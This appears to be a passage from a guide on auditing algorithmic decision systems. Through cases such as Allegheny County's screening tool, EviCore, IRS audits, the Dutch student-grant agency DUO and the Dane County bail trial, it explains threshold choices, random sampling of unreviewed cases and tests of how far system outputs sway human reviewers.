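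The county has also moved the cut-offs. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes an earlier low-risk rule that required a score below 11 and no child under 12. Under that rule, a report with a score of 12 about an only child aged nine had no default. Now the default is not to investigate, and this change did not require a new model. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), leadership drove such changes, with input from frontline staff and data analysis.

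#### The 2023 audit

*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, examines these design choices as policy decisions. The county gave the auditors the model's weights, anonymised records with about 800 variables, and three months of data from the tool's use in early 2021.

The auditors applied different scoring rules to the same test data. When each child kept an individual score, most scores were about equally common among Black and non-Black families. The household rule labeled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. Household size did not explain the gap, but for reports involving five or more people, the high-risk rule recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black households.

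The audit also tested whether the model needed all its data. The model's developers judged accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to one who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Leaving out juvenile probation records lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with such records who were labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%. Leaving out variables that permanently mark a person, such as whether a parent was ever in the county jail, had the same effect on the AUC and narrowed the gap for reports with five or more people from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

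Before the model produced any scores, its developers selected its variables using a statistical threshold that they called "rather arbitrary" in a footnote to their 2017 report. A different threshold could have changed whether a family's mental health diagnoses counted towards its score.

These results show how much the design matters, but not that the additional Black households labelled high-risk were safe. To judge that, an auditor would have to compare what happened to children in households with the same score. Even this comparison would have a weakness, because the outcome is removal from home, which depends on earlier decisions by the same child welfare system. The detailed analysis also covers a version of the model that the county had replaced before the audit came out.

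#### The county's response and the tool today

The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published. In March 2023, Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* reported that a county spokesman did not answer detailed questions about the criticism. But the county defended its use of disability-related data, saying it could help predict outcomes. The article also reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the tool discriminated against disabled people.

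In a 2024 report, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues that the tool reduced racial disparities. This is the nearest thing to a reply to the audit, though the report does not list the audit among its references. There is evidence for the county's claim. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the tool, reports involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. They estimate that the tool reduced this gap by about 3 points, mostly among cases scoring 18 to 20. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, and their estimate assumes that the rates for the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. An outside evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), found that racial differences generally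 narrowed but did not disappear. It attributes the change to the combination of the tool and the policies around it, so it can't separate the model's effect from that of the thresholds.

The county compares the tool with staff working without it, while the ACLU compares it with other possible designs. The tool may have narrowed the racial gap even if a different household rule would have narrowed it further. A county that considers only the first comparison has no reason to revisit its cut-offs.

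The county's capacity to investigate may also matter. The Associated Press reported that Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, said in 2021 that the overall screen-in rate had "remained totally flat" since the tool's introduction. The tool apparently changed which families the county investigated more than how many. If the number of investigators is fixed, lowering the cut-off from 18 to 17 might displace other investigations instead of adding to the total.

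The tool remains in use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as a support for professional judgement, not a replacement.

### Turning the dial at EviCore

Changing a threshold can alter outcomes even if the model stays the same. In 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary that decides for other insurers whether to approve treatment in advance. Its algorithm estimates how likely each request is to be approved and can approve requests automatically. Requests that score below a threshold go to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can deny them.

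Five former employees said EviCore could adjust the algorithm to send more requests to review, which some insiders called turning "the dial". For example, EviCore sends a request with an 80% chance of approval to a reviewer if the threshold is 95%, but approves it at once if the threshold is 75%. More reviews lead to more denials, partly because reviewers notice doubtful points that the algorithm misses. According to former employees, when EviCore needed to show larger savings, it sometimes increased reviews without telling its clients. It also reduced reviews after doctors or employers complained about denials.

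If the estimates are accurate, a request at the 95% threshold has a 5% chance of denial. Under the break-even rule, reviewing it is justified only if a denial is worth at least 20 times the cost of the review. At the 75% threshold, a denial needs to be worth only four times the cost.

For an expensive procedure, even the higher threshold is easy to justify financially. A heart catheterisation costs about $3,500, and one former EviCore doctor had to decide at least 15 cases an hour. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, a four-minute review costs about $13, and *p*∗ is 0.4%. On that basis, the company should review nearly everything. But the calculation counts every denial as a saving, even when the patient needed the procedure. Under some contracts EviCore keeps part or all of what it saves, and patients bear the consequences of a wrong denial.

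Cigna, speaking for EviCore, said that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up approvals and that the teams developing them work separately from reviewers. Both statements could be true even if the threshold is adjustable, because a request that isn't automatically approved goes to review. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told the reporters that changing the number of reviews did not appear to violate any standards, although he found contracts that reward lower spending troubling. An audit that only checked compliance might therefore find nothing to report. An auditor with a wider scope could ask for a log showing when each threshold change was made, who requested it and whether the client knew, then compare denial rates before and after each change.

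The auditor should also count incoming requests. In Vermont, where EviCore reviewed scans for the state's Medicaid programme, cardiology requests fell by 38% in little more than a year. EviCore calls this the "sentinel effect". Cigna says doctors order fewer inappropriate services once they know the latest evidence, while doctors say the process discourages legitimate requests. A sensitivity analysis based on past requests can't detect either effect, because it assumes the same requests would arrive whatever the threshold.

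## Sampling the cases no reviewer saw

The estimates for a lower threshold at the benefits office depend partly on 1,500 claims that the office paid without review, so nobody knows how many were wrong. The same is true of the other 5,500 unreviewed claims. An auditor can estimate the number by having someone review a random sample of all the unreviewed claims.

### Selective labels

In statistics, a *label* is the true answer for a case, such as whether a claimant was eligible. *Selective labels* arise when an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as an example. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime before trial. If a judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether he would have done either. In child welfare, as *Ground(less) Truth*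 (2023) points out, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are known only for families the agency investigated. Medical researchers have long studied a related problem, *verification bias*. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive examination.

The benefits office knows the correct decision for the 3,000 claims it reviewed. If it measures the model's accuracy only on those claims, it will miss every wrongful payment below the review threshold.

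Analysts often correct for missing cases by giving more weight to known cases that resemble them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail here, even if the data contain everything that influenced the decision. At the benefits office, no claim with a score of 0.30 ever went to a reviewer, so there are no similar claims to give more weight to. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results only when selection depends on recorded information alone and every kind of case has some chance of selection. A random sample meets both conditions. A judge who reacts to something in the courtroom that isn't in the data violates the first, and the office's threshold violates the second.

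A review can't supply all the missing information. Rereading a detained defendant's file doesn't show whether he would have come to court. A recruiter who rereads a rejected résumé can say whether she would have shortlisted the applicant, but not how well the applicant would have done the job. Eligibility for a benefit is easier to establish because it depends on facts that exist whether or not anyone checks them.

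### Drawing the sample

The auditor first defines the pool of unreviewed cases. At the benefits office, these are the 7,000 claims paid without review and the 400 forms that the identity check stopped. The auditor samples the two groups separately because a mistake in the first pays an ineligible person, while a mistake in the second leaves an eligible person unpaid.

If software screens people out, auditors should sample more rejections than acceptances. *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision* (Strydom, 2026) makes this argument about software that screens enquiries for law firms. A lawyer can still catch an enquiry that the software wrongly accepted, but nobody sees one that it wrongly rejected.

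Next, the auditor draws cases at random within each group. The 400 unreviewed claims in the sample scope statement would be enough to estimate an overall error rate, but to compare groups A and B, the auditor draws 500 from each. A computer should pick the claims from the complete list, since staff asked to choose "typical" claims may choose tidy ones.

As in the re-routing experiment, reviewers need enough time and evidence. They should not see the scores or know which claims the office paid without review. The auditor can hide this by mixing the sample with claims from the ordinary review queue, much as DWP mixes random cases into its referrals.

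The auditor then scales up the results within each group. Group A has 4,000 unreviewed claims, so each of the 500 sampled claims stands for eight. Group B has 3,000, so each sampled claim stands for six. Pooling the two samples would give the wrong total, because the auditor sampled a larger share of group B.

### The benefits example completed

Suppose 30 of the sampled claims in group A and five in group B are ineligible. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95 out of 100 samples.

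| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Refused | 300 | 600 |
| Unreviewed | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Ineligible in the sample of 500 | 30 (6%) | 5 (1%) |
| Ineligible among all unreviewed claims | 240 (160 to 340) | 30 (10 to 70) |
| Share of ineligible claims that reviewers caught | 56% (47% to 65%) | 95% (90% to 98%) |
| Share of eligible people whom the office checked | 16% | 32% |

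In group A, reviewers caught 300 of an estimated 540 ineligible claims (56%). Of the estimated 4,460 eligible people, 700 (16%) went through a review. In group B, reviewers caught 600 of an estimated 630 ineligible claims (95%), and 1,400 of the estimated 4,370 eligible people (32%) went through a review. Sampling error changes the share of eligible people reviewed by less than half a percentage point in either direction.

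The refusal rate of 30% in both groups therefore didn't reveal that the office paid almost half of the ineligible claimants in group A, or that it checked eligible people in group B twice as often as those in group A. A threshold that corresponds to a 24% risk in group A and a 12% risk in group B can explain why the office reviewed 20% of group A and 40% of group B. The difference in ineligibility, at about 11% in group A and 13% in group B, is too small to explain that gap.

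These estimates assume that the reviewers are right. When errors are rare, even careful reviewers can distort the result. If they wrongly judge 1% of eligible claimants to be ineligible, they will report about five ineligible claimants in a sample of 500 that contains none. That would account for the entire result for group B. A second person should therefore recheck every claim that the first reviewer calls ineligible, and some of the others. The refusals may also contain mistakes. If 8% of those in group A were wrong, the office caught 276 ineligible claims there instead of 300, and the share it caught falls to 53%.

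### When the sample contains few errors or none

Lawyers use the same method to check document searches. In a large American lawsuit, each side may have to go through millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents, and lawyers read from the top until they decide to stop. In an *elusion test*, they then draw a random sample of the documents they did not read and calculate the share that is relevant, called the elusion rate.

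A review can have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of the relevant documents. Suppose the lawyers left 100,000 documents unread, and 15 of a sample of 1,500 are relevant. The elusion rate is 1%, so they missed about 1,000 relevant documents. If they had found 9,000, they have about 90% of the total, but if they had found only 1,000, they have about half. The auditor always has to compare the estimated number of misses with the number of relevant cases found.

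A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the pool has none, but it does limit how many there are likely to be. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. Finding no errors in 300 cases gives an upper bound of about 1%, which in a pool of 7,000 claims still allows up to 70 wrong payments. A clean sample of 30 allows an error rate of almost 10%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, an auditor has to review about 3,000 cases without finding an error.

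### Random audits of American tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects most tax returns for audit by risk, but for years its National Research Program has also examined a random sample, almost line by line. The sample can show which taxpayers the targeted audits miss. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used random audits to show that people understate their taxes more often as their income rises. In the most recent years the paper covered, the IRS audited the lowest earners at the same rate as the highest.

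Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used the programme to investigate a racial disparity in audit rates. They had data on about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 targeted audits, plus 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They then calculated the gap in audit rates with two formulas, one likely to understate it and the other to overstate it. They checked this approach against voter records from North Carolina, which include race.

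By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues reported the same range in the version published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants.

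Audit rates alone can't show whether Black claimants underreported more. The random audits supply the missing information through Bayes' rule, a formula for turning one conditional probability into another. For people in one group who underreport by a given amount:

chance of an audit = (share of audited people who underreport by that amount × group's audit rate) ÷ share of the whole group who underreport by that amount

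In group A of the benefits example, 30% of reviewed claims were ineligible, the office reviewed 20% of claims, and 10.8% of all claims were ineligible, a figure that can come only from the random sample. An ineligible claimant in that group therefore had a 56% chance of a review (30% × 20% ÷ 10.8%). When Elzayn and colleagues applied the same formula to the tax credit, they found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others at every level of underreporting.

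To find the cause, the researchers simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit and tested them on the random sample. According to the IRS, the model behind its main programme for these claimants targets people who claim too much in refundable credits, which can lead to a payment from the government. The simulation selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others when it used that objective, and at a lower rate when the objective was to find the most unpaid tax of any kind. Many of the largest underreporters had hidden business income, and those people were disproportionately not Black. A model that targets only excess credits gives them too low a priority, because much of what they owe is ordinary income tax.

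The choice of objective therefore mattered more than any reference to race, which the selection process did not use. In the simulation, audits selected under the alternative objective detected more unpaid tax, but each cost more because business income is harder to check than a child's eligibility. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the average audit of a recipient of the credit takes only five hours.

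The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so the simulations only approximate it. Some findings of underreporting may also be wrong. The IRS conducts most targeted audits of these claimants by post and generally disallows the claim if the person doesn't reply in time. An auditor who samples unreviewed cases should count non-respondents separately from people who were ineligible.

According to Brown Watch's commentary *The IRS Finally Acknowledged that Racial Disparities in Taxpayer Audit Rates*, the agency accepted that the disparity exists and committed to re-evaluating the mechanisms behind it. The commentary argues that adjusting the algorithm is not enough and calls on the IRS to publish it.

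### Student grants in the Netherlands

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, had random samples too, but they were too small to answer the most important question. DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple points system to look for students who falsely claimed to have moved out. Students got more points if they were in vocational education, were young or lived near their parents. Staff worked down the list and chose whom to investigate. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), inspectors visited almost 27,000 students in those years, and DUO accused almost 10,000 of fraud.

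In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. Legal clients are a sample from the very end of the process, so the figure could not show where the disparity arose. DUO commissioned the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit to investigate. For Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the national statistics office counted students by origin at each step, without disclosing the background of any individual. These are the figures for 2014:

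| Step | Students | Non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Classed as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Found to have misused the grant | 1,240 | 86.3% |

The points system increased the group's share because vocational students and students who live near their parents more often have a non-European background. The staff's choices increased it further. Among students the system classed as high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. Work instructions may have contributed to this difference, since they exempted student housing from visits and treated living with relatives as suspicious. Algorithm Audit's earlier report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), suggested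 that the instructions also made staff count a short distance from the parents, which the points system had already counted.

Students could object to DUO's findings, and objections succeeded equally often regardless of the student's origin. An audit that began with the objections would therefore have found equal treatment.

In the last row of the table, about 60% of checks on students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with 16% for everyone else. This does not establish that misuse was more common in the first group as a whole. Algorithm Audit describes a magnifying-glass effect, in which DUO looked harder at one group and so found more misuse there. Algorithm Audit also couldn't examine whether inspectors judged similar homes differently.

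DUO checked 387 randomly selected students in 2014 and found misuse in 3.6% of cases, or about 14 students. In 2017 it checked 293 and found misuse in 3.8%. If 22% of the 2014 sample had a non-European background, that group had about 85 students, and at the average rate, about three of them would have misused the grant. One case more or less would change the group's rate by more than a percentage point.

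The samples were still useful for other purposes. Algorithm Audit found that they supported using some categories of distance as risk criteria, but gave too little support for using age and type of education. They also indicate how much misuse DUO missed. Each targeted check was about ten times as likely to uncover misuse as a random one. But if the 2014 sample was representative, about 9,000 students (between 5,000 and 15,000) misused the grant, and the targeted checks found 1,240 of them, or roughly one in seven.

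Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, faced the same lack of labels when they audited the system again. DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in their data, about 1%, so they could measure who was classified as high-risk but not whether the classification was correct. They also tested a method for auditors who have no data on origin, using software to group similar students and find groups that the points system treated differently. In one group, half of the students were classified as high-risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In another, 3% were classified as high-risk, and an estimated 10% had a non-European background. An auditor can use groups like these to decide where to draw larger samples.

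The education minister called the results "lamentable", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reported that DUO had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked.

### The burden on innocent people

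Most people in a random sample have done nothing wrong. In DUO's 2014 sample, about 373 of 387 students were entitled to their grant, and in the benefits example, 965 of the 1,000 sampled claimants were eligible. At £100 a review, the benefits sample costs £100,000. If each check on an eligible person also does £100 of harm, the total cost is £196,500, while stopping 35 wrongful payments of £1,000 saves £35,000. The sample is worth the money only if the office also uses the results for more than stopping those payments, for example to correct a threshold that treats two groups differently.

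The auditor can reduce the harm by having reviewers work from records the office already holds and contact a claimant only if those don't settle the matter. Reviewers can also check claims after payment, so that nobody waits for money. This would avoid the delays seen in the United States, where about two-thirds of audits of people who claim the tax credit take place before the refund, and the IRS normally freezes the refund until the audit is over. If the office needs to contact someone, it should explain that it chose them by lottery.

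Random checks give everyone in a group the same chance of inconvenience, but they are hard to justify in some fields. An unannounced visit from a child welfare investigator can frighten a family that nobody has reason to suspect. In such fields, the auditor might first reread the case files and check whether later hospital or police records indicate harm. This evidence is weaker because some harm never appears in those records.

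When errors are rare, the auditor can sample more heavily where they are likely, such as just below the threshold. Every claim must still have a known chance of selection above zero. A sampled claim that had a one in two chance of selection counts as two claims in the estimate, and one that had a one in 20 chance counts as 20.

### How much sampling automation needs

A single sample also becomes outdated. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes that a company should let software approve transactions only while recent random audits show an error rate below a set limit, and send everything else to staff. Past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate, because fraud may have changed since. The company therefore has to state in advance how fast it thinks the rate could rise, and add an allowance for that rise to its estimate.

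The exact form of the rule of three gives the smallest sample that could be enough. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%, a company needs at least 149 audits without an error. If the rate may have risen by one percentage point since the audits, the company has to show that it was below 1% then, which takes 299 error-free audits. Deng's method needs a larger sample because it tests many possible thresholds at once and has to allow for chance findings.

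In one example from a set of online payments, 6,643 random audits had found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.91%, below the limit of 2%, so the software could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Staff reviewed the remaining 490 and made 308 random checks, which meant they looked at about a quarter of all payments. The audits were 15 days old on average. If the company had allowed for the fraud rate rising by 0.01 percentage points a day, the bound would have been 2.06% and that threshold would have failed.

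Auditing more payments can reduce the total work for staff. In the same data, staff had to look at 27.0% of payments when the company audited 5% at random, 23.2% when it audited 10%, and 37.6% when it audited 30%. With too few audits, the software was not allowed to approve many payments, and with too many, the audits themselves took up staff time. Automation also fell when audit results were late. In a set of bitcoin transactions, a delay of seven periods cut the share that software could handle from 75.3% to 42.4%.

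Deng simulated the audits and delays on public data, so the figures don't show how real analysts would handle them. The best audit rate differed between data sets, so 10% is not a general recommendation.

The benefits office could begin by checking a random 5% of the claims it pays without review. Checking these 350 claims every six months would cost £35,000 and add about 12% to the reviewers' workload. If 14 of them were ineligible, the estimated error rate would be 4%, with an interval from about 2% to 7%. The office should sample more heavily for a while when it replaces model 4.2 with version 4.3.

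## Testing how far a system's output sways the reviewer

The auditor needs to know whether the software changed the decision on claims that reach a reviewer. Suppose the benefits office adds a recommendation to the reviewer's screen, either "pay" or "refuse". The easiest figure to report is the *override rate*, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer decides against the system's output.

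If reviewers override 40 of 1,000 recommendations, the 4% override rate doesn't show how many errors they missed. The system may have made 40 errors, all of which the reviewers corrected, or 200, of which they missed 160. A high rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers may be correcting the system's errors or rejecting sound recommendations.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for instance by refusing a claim even though an employer's letter proves that the claimant is eligible. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to disregard useful outputs after seeing the system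 make mistakes.

To tell these apart, the auditor needs evidence of what reviewers would have decided without the output, or of how they respond when the output is wrong. The tests below start with the cheapest.

### Time spent and screens opened

Many case-management systems record when a reviewer opened a claim, which documents he looked at and when he decided. The auditor can use these logs without disturbing anyone's work. An average of a second or so per case, as in the reports on Cigna, is a warning sign, but it is more useful to compare the time reviewers spend on files that support the recommendation with the time they spend on files that contradict it. If reviewers are checking the recommendation, they should take longer when the file contradicts it. If they spend four minutes either way, they may not be noticing the conflict.

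Logs are better evidence that a reviewer neglected a document than that he considered it. If he never opened the employer's letter, he can't have weighed it, unless the summary quoted it. But he may have opened the letter without reading it, and the time logged may include time he spent away from his desk.

### Recording a judgement first

In a *judgement-first design*, the reviewer records a provisional decision before seeing the system's recommendation and a final decision afterwards. Suppose reviewers do this for 500 claims. Their provisional decisions differ from the recommendation on 100 claims, and they switch to the recommendation on 40 of these, so it changed 8% of the decisions. Someone who has seen neither the recommendations nor the reviewers' decisions can then decide the 40 claims again. If 25 of the switches were right and 15 wrong, the recommendation corrected more mistakes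 than it caused.

Asking reviewers for a provisional decision adds a step to every claim. It also changes the behavior the auditor is trying to measure, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it more than they would in ordinary work. Others may enter a careless first answer because they know that help is coming. The provisional decision is also subject to earlier influences. The reviewer has already seen the mismatch flag and the software's summary, and he knows that the claim is in the review queue because something about it looked risky.

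An office can also keep the design permanently as a safeguard, which gives the auditor a continuous record of how often reviewers change their minds.

### Planting known errors

The auditor can also test reviewers with claims whose correct outcome is known, for example by attaching wrong recommendations to 60 closed claims and mixing them into the queue. If reviewers reject 40 of the 60 recommendations, they caught 67% of the errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 77%.

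A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error, so the auditor also has to count how often reviewers override correct recommendations. Some planted errors should wrongly recommend payment and others refusal, because staff may be alert to only one kind. Each error must be detectable from the file, because reviewers could otherwise catch it only by luck.

Someone has to remove the planted claims before the office sends letters or money. The office should tell its staff that it runs such tests, but not which claims are planted. Staff may be more careful when they know about the tests, so the results could overstate their ordinary performance.

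### An accidental test in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Allegheny County showed child welfare staff some incorrect risk scores, which would be hard to defend doing deliberately. De-Arteaga and her colleagues studied 11,802 referrals that call workers handled after the county introduced its screening tool. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. The researchers recalculated the scores and found that most were the same as those the workers had seen, or close to them.

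Workers sent only 66% of the referrals labeled "mandatory screen-in" for investigation, even though overriding the label required a supervisor's approval. They sent 57% of the referrals that had been given the label in error.

The workers responded more clearly to scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. The outcomes supported these choices. More than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other families in the same range. Scores that were too high made little visible difference, except in the highest range.

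De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the workers did not follow the tool blindly. They suggest this was because the workers heard the call itself, had learned to decide without a score, and could look up the family's records, which often contained the correct data. The tool did not explain its scores, and the researchers are unsure whether this helped or hurt. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

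The fault was not a randomised experiment, and the recalculated score, though a better prediction, can still be wrong about a child. The 57% figure also doesn't show how many of those families the workers would have investigated without the label. The tool could therefore have influenced the workers substantially even though they resisted wrong labels. After the tool's introduction, the investigation rate for referrals whose recalculated score was in the mandatory range rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

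### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Sometimes the software's own rules create a comparison. If the benefits office shows reviewers a "high risk" label on claims that score 0.80 or more, then, as with the review threshold, a sudden jump in the refusal rate at 0.80 would probably come from the label. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity* design. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier studies that used thresholds or the staggered introduction of a tool for such comparisons.

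If reviewers refused 33% of 200 claims just below the threshold and 41% of 200 just above it, the difference would be 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. The auditor can enlarge the sample by including claims further from the threshold, but then has to account for riskier claims deserving more refusals anyway.

The test doesn't change how anyone is treated, but it works only if the label is the only thing that changes at the threshold. In Allegheny, a jump at the mandatory score would reflect both the label and the need for a supervisor's approval. The test also requires that reviewers not see the score, since someone who sees 0.79 may treat it like 0.81. Even a clean result shows the label's effect only on claims near the threshold, not on one that scores 0.95.

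### Withholding the output at random

The most direct test is to show the output for a random half of the cases and hide it for the rest. As in the re-routing experiment, the effect is the difference between the two halves:

effect = refusal rate with the output shown − refusal rate with it withheld

Suppose the office does this with 800 claims. Reviewers refuse 144 of the 400 claims with a recommendation (36%) and 120 of the 400 without one (30%). The estimated effect is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 12.5. The recommendation may have caused about one in six of the refusals in the first group, but because the interval includes zero, it may also have had no effect.

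The auditor needs about 960 claims in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 6 points. At the office's current rate of 3,000 reviews in six months, reviewing them all takes almost four months.

A reviewer who sees the recommendation on every other claim may learn to predict it on the rest, which would shrink the measured difference. Showing the recommendation to only some reviewers avoids this, but differences between the reviewers then make the effect harder to measure. Both versions measure only the effect of what appears on the screen, not the effect of the software choosing which claims the reviewers see.

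A small average effect can also hide two larger effects that cancel out. For example, the recommendation may increase refusals of some claims and reduce refusals of others by the same number. The auditor should therefore calculate the effect separately for "pay" and "refuse" recommendations.

### The Dane County trial

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court decisions. The assessment uses a person's age and nine factors, mostly from their criminal history, to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for the first hearing after an arrest, either cash bail or a "signature bond",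 which is a signed promise to return.

A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation in even-numbered cases, and the judge decided without them in odd-numbered ones. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the paper analyses 1,891 cases from the first year.

Imai's team found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. But the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published from the same trial allow a closer look:

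| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Decisions that differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge set cash bail equally often with and without the printout, but with it, the judge set bail more often when the formula recommended it and less often when it did not. Agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points (95% interval about 1.7 to 9.5).

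The last row also shows how an override rate can mislead. The judge disagreed with 30.1% of the recommendations without having seen them, but with only one in four after seeing the printout. The printout therefore removed almost a fifth of the disagreements, even though overriding one recommendation in four makes the judge seem independent.

Imai and colleagues also report tentative evidence that the printout affected men and women differently. By their counts, the share of women who got cash bail fell from 20.9% to 16.2%, while the share of men rose from 26.4% to 28.2%. The data included only 400 women, so the drop among women could easily be due to chance. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

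The results are preliminary and come from a single county. The printout also contained the criminal history and age used to calculate the scores, so the trial can't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of having these facts on one sheet.

### Whether the advice improved the decisions

The printout could improve the judge's decisions, so Ben-Michael's team asked whether the judge made fewer mistakes with it. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or set cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The court never observes the second kind of mistake, which is the selective-labels problem again.

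Random assignment gets around part of it. Let *a* be the share of all arrestees who would appear in court if they got a signature bond. The share who wrongly got cash bail is *a* minus the share who got a signature bond and appeared. Nobody knows *a*, but it is the same on average in both halves of the trial, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one half from the other:

change in error rate = change in the share who got a signature bond and missed court − change in the share who got one and appeared

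The counts in the first paper allow a rough calculation. With the printout, 23.3% of arrestees got a signature bond and missed court, and 51.1% got one and appeared. Without it, the figures were 23.1% and 51.6%. The error rate was therefore about 0.8 percentage points higher with the printout, with a margin of error of around 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in their more refined analysis.

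On its own, the recommendation made significantly more mistakes than the judge when predicting missed court dates and violent crime, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. A language model also did worse than the judge, but the test dates from 2024 and current models are much more capable.

The research group has since run another trial of the same assessment, in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial to compare judges alone, judges with the assessment and the assessment alone. The researchers had all the information available to the judges in Utah, whereas in Dane County they lacked some of what the judge knew, such as the arrestee's ties to the community. The fuller information makes estimates of how the assessment would perform alone more plausible.

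### Biased recommendations in hiring

People can be much easier to sway. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Names and memberships of student or heritage groups signaled whether a candidate was white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. All the candidates were men.

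Some scenarios showed no recommendations, and others showed neutral or biased ones that the researchers had simulated. The moderately biased recommendations copied the biases of real language models. For well-paid jobs, for example, 83.5% of them favoured white candidates over Black ones. The severely biased recommendations always favoured one group. The researchers also reversed each bias, so some recommendations went against common stereotypes.

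Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants favoured the recommended group up to 90% of the time, whichever group it was. According to HR Dive, the figure of about 90% is for severely biased recommendations, so participants corrected the bias only slightly.

Experience with hiring or with AI made no difference. Participants' opinion of the recommendations mattered, but some who thought them poor or unimportant still followed them. People who took a test of unconscious associations before starting were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

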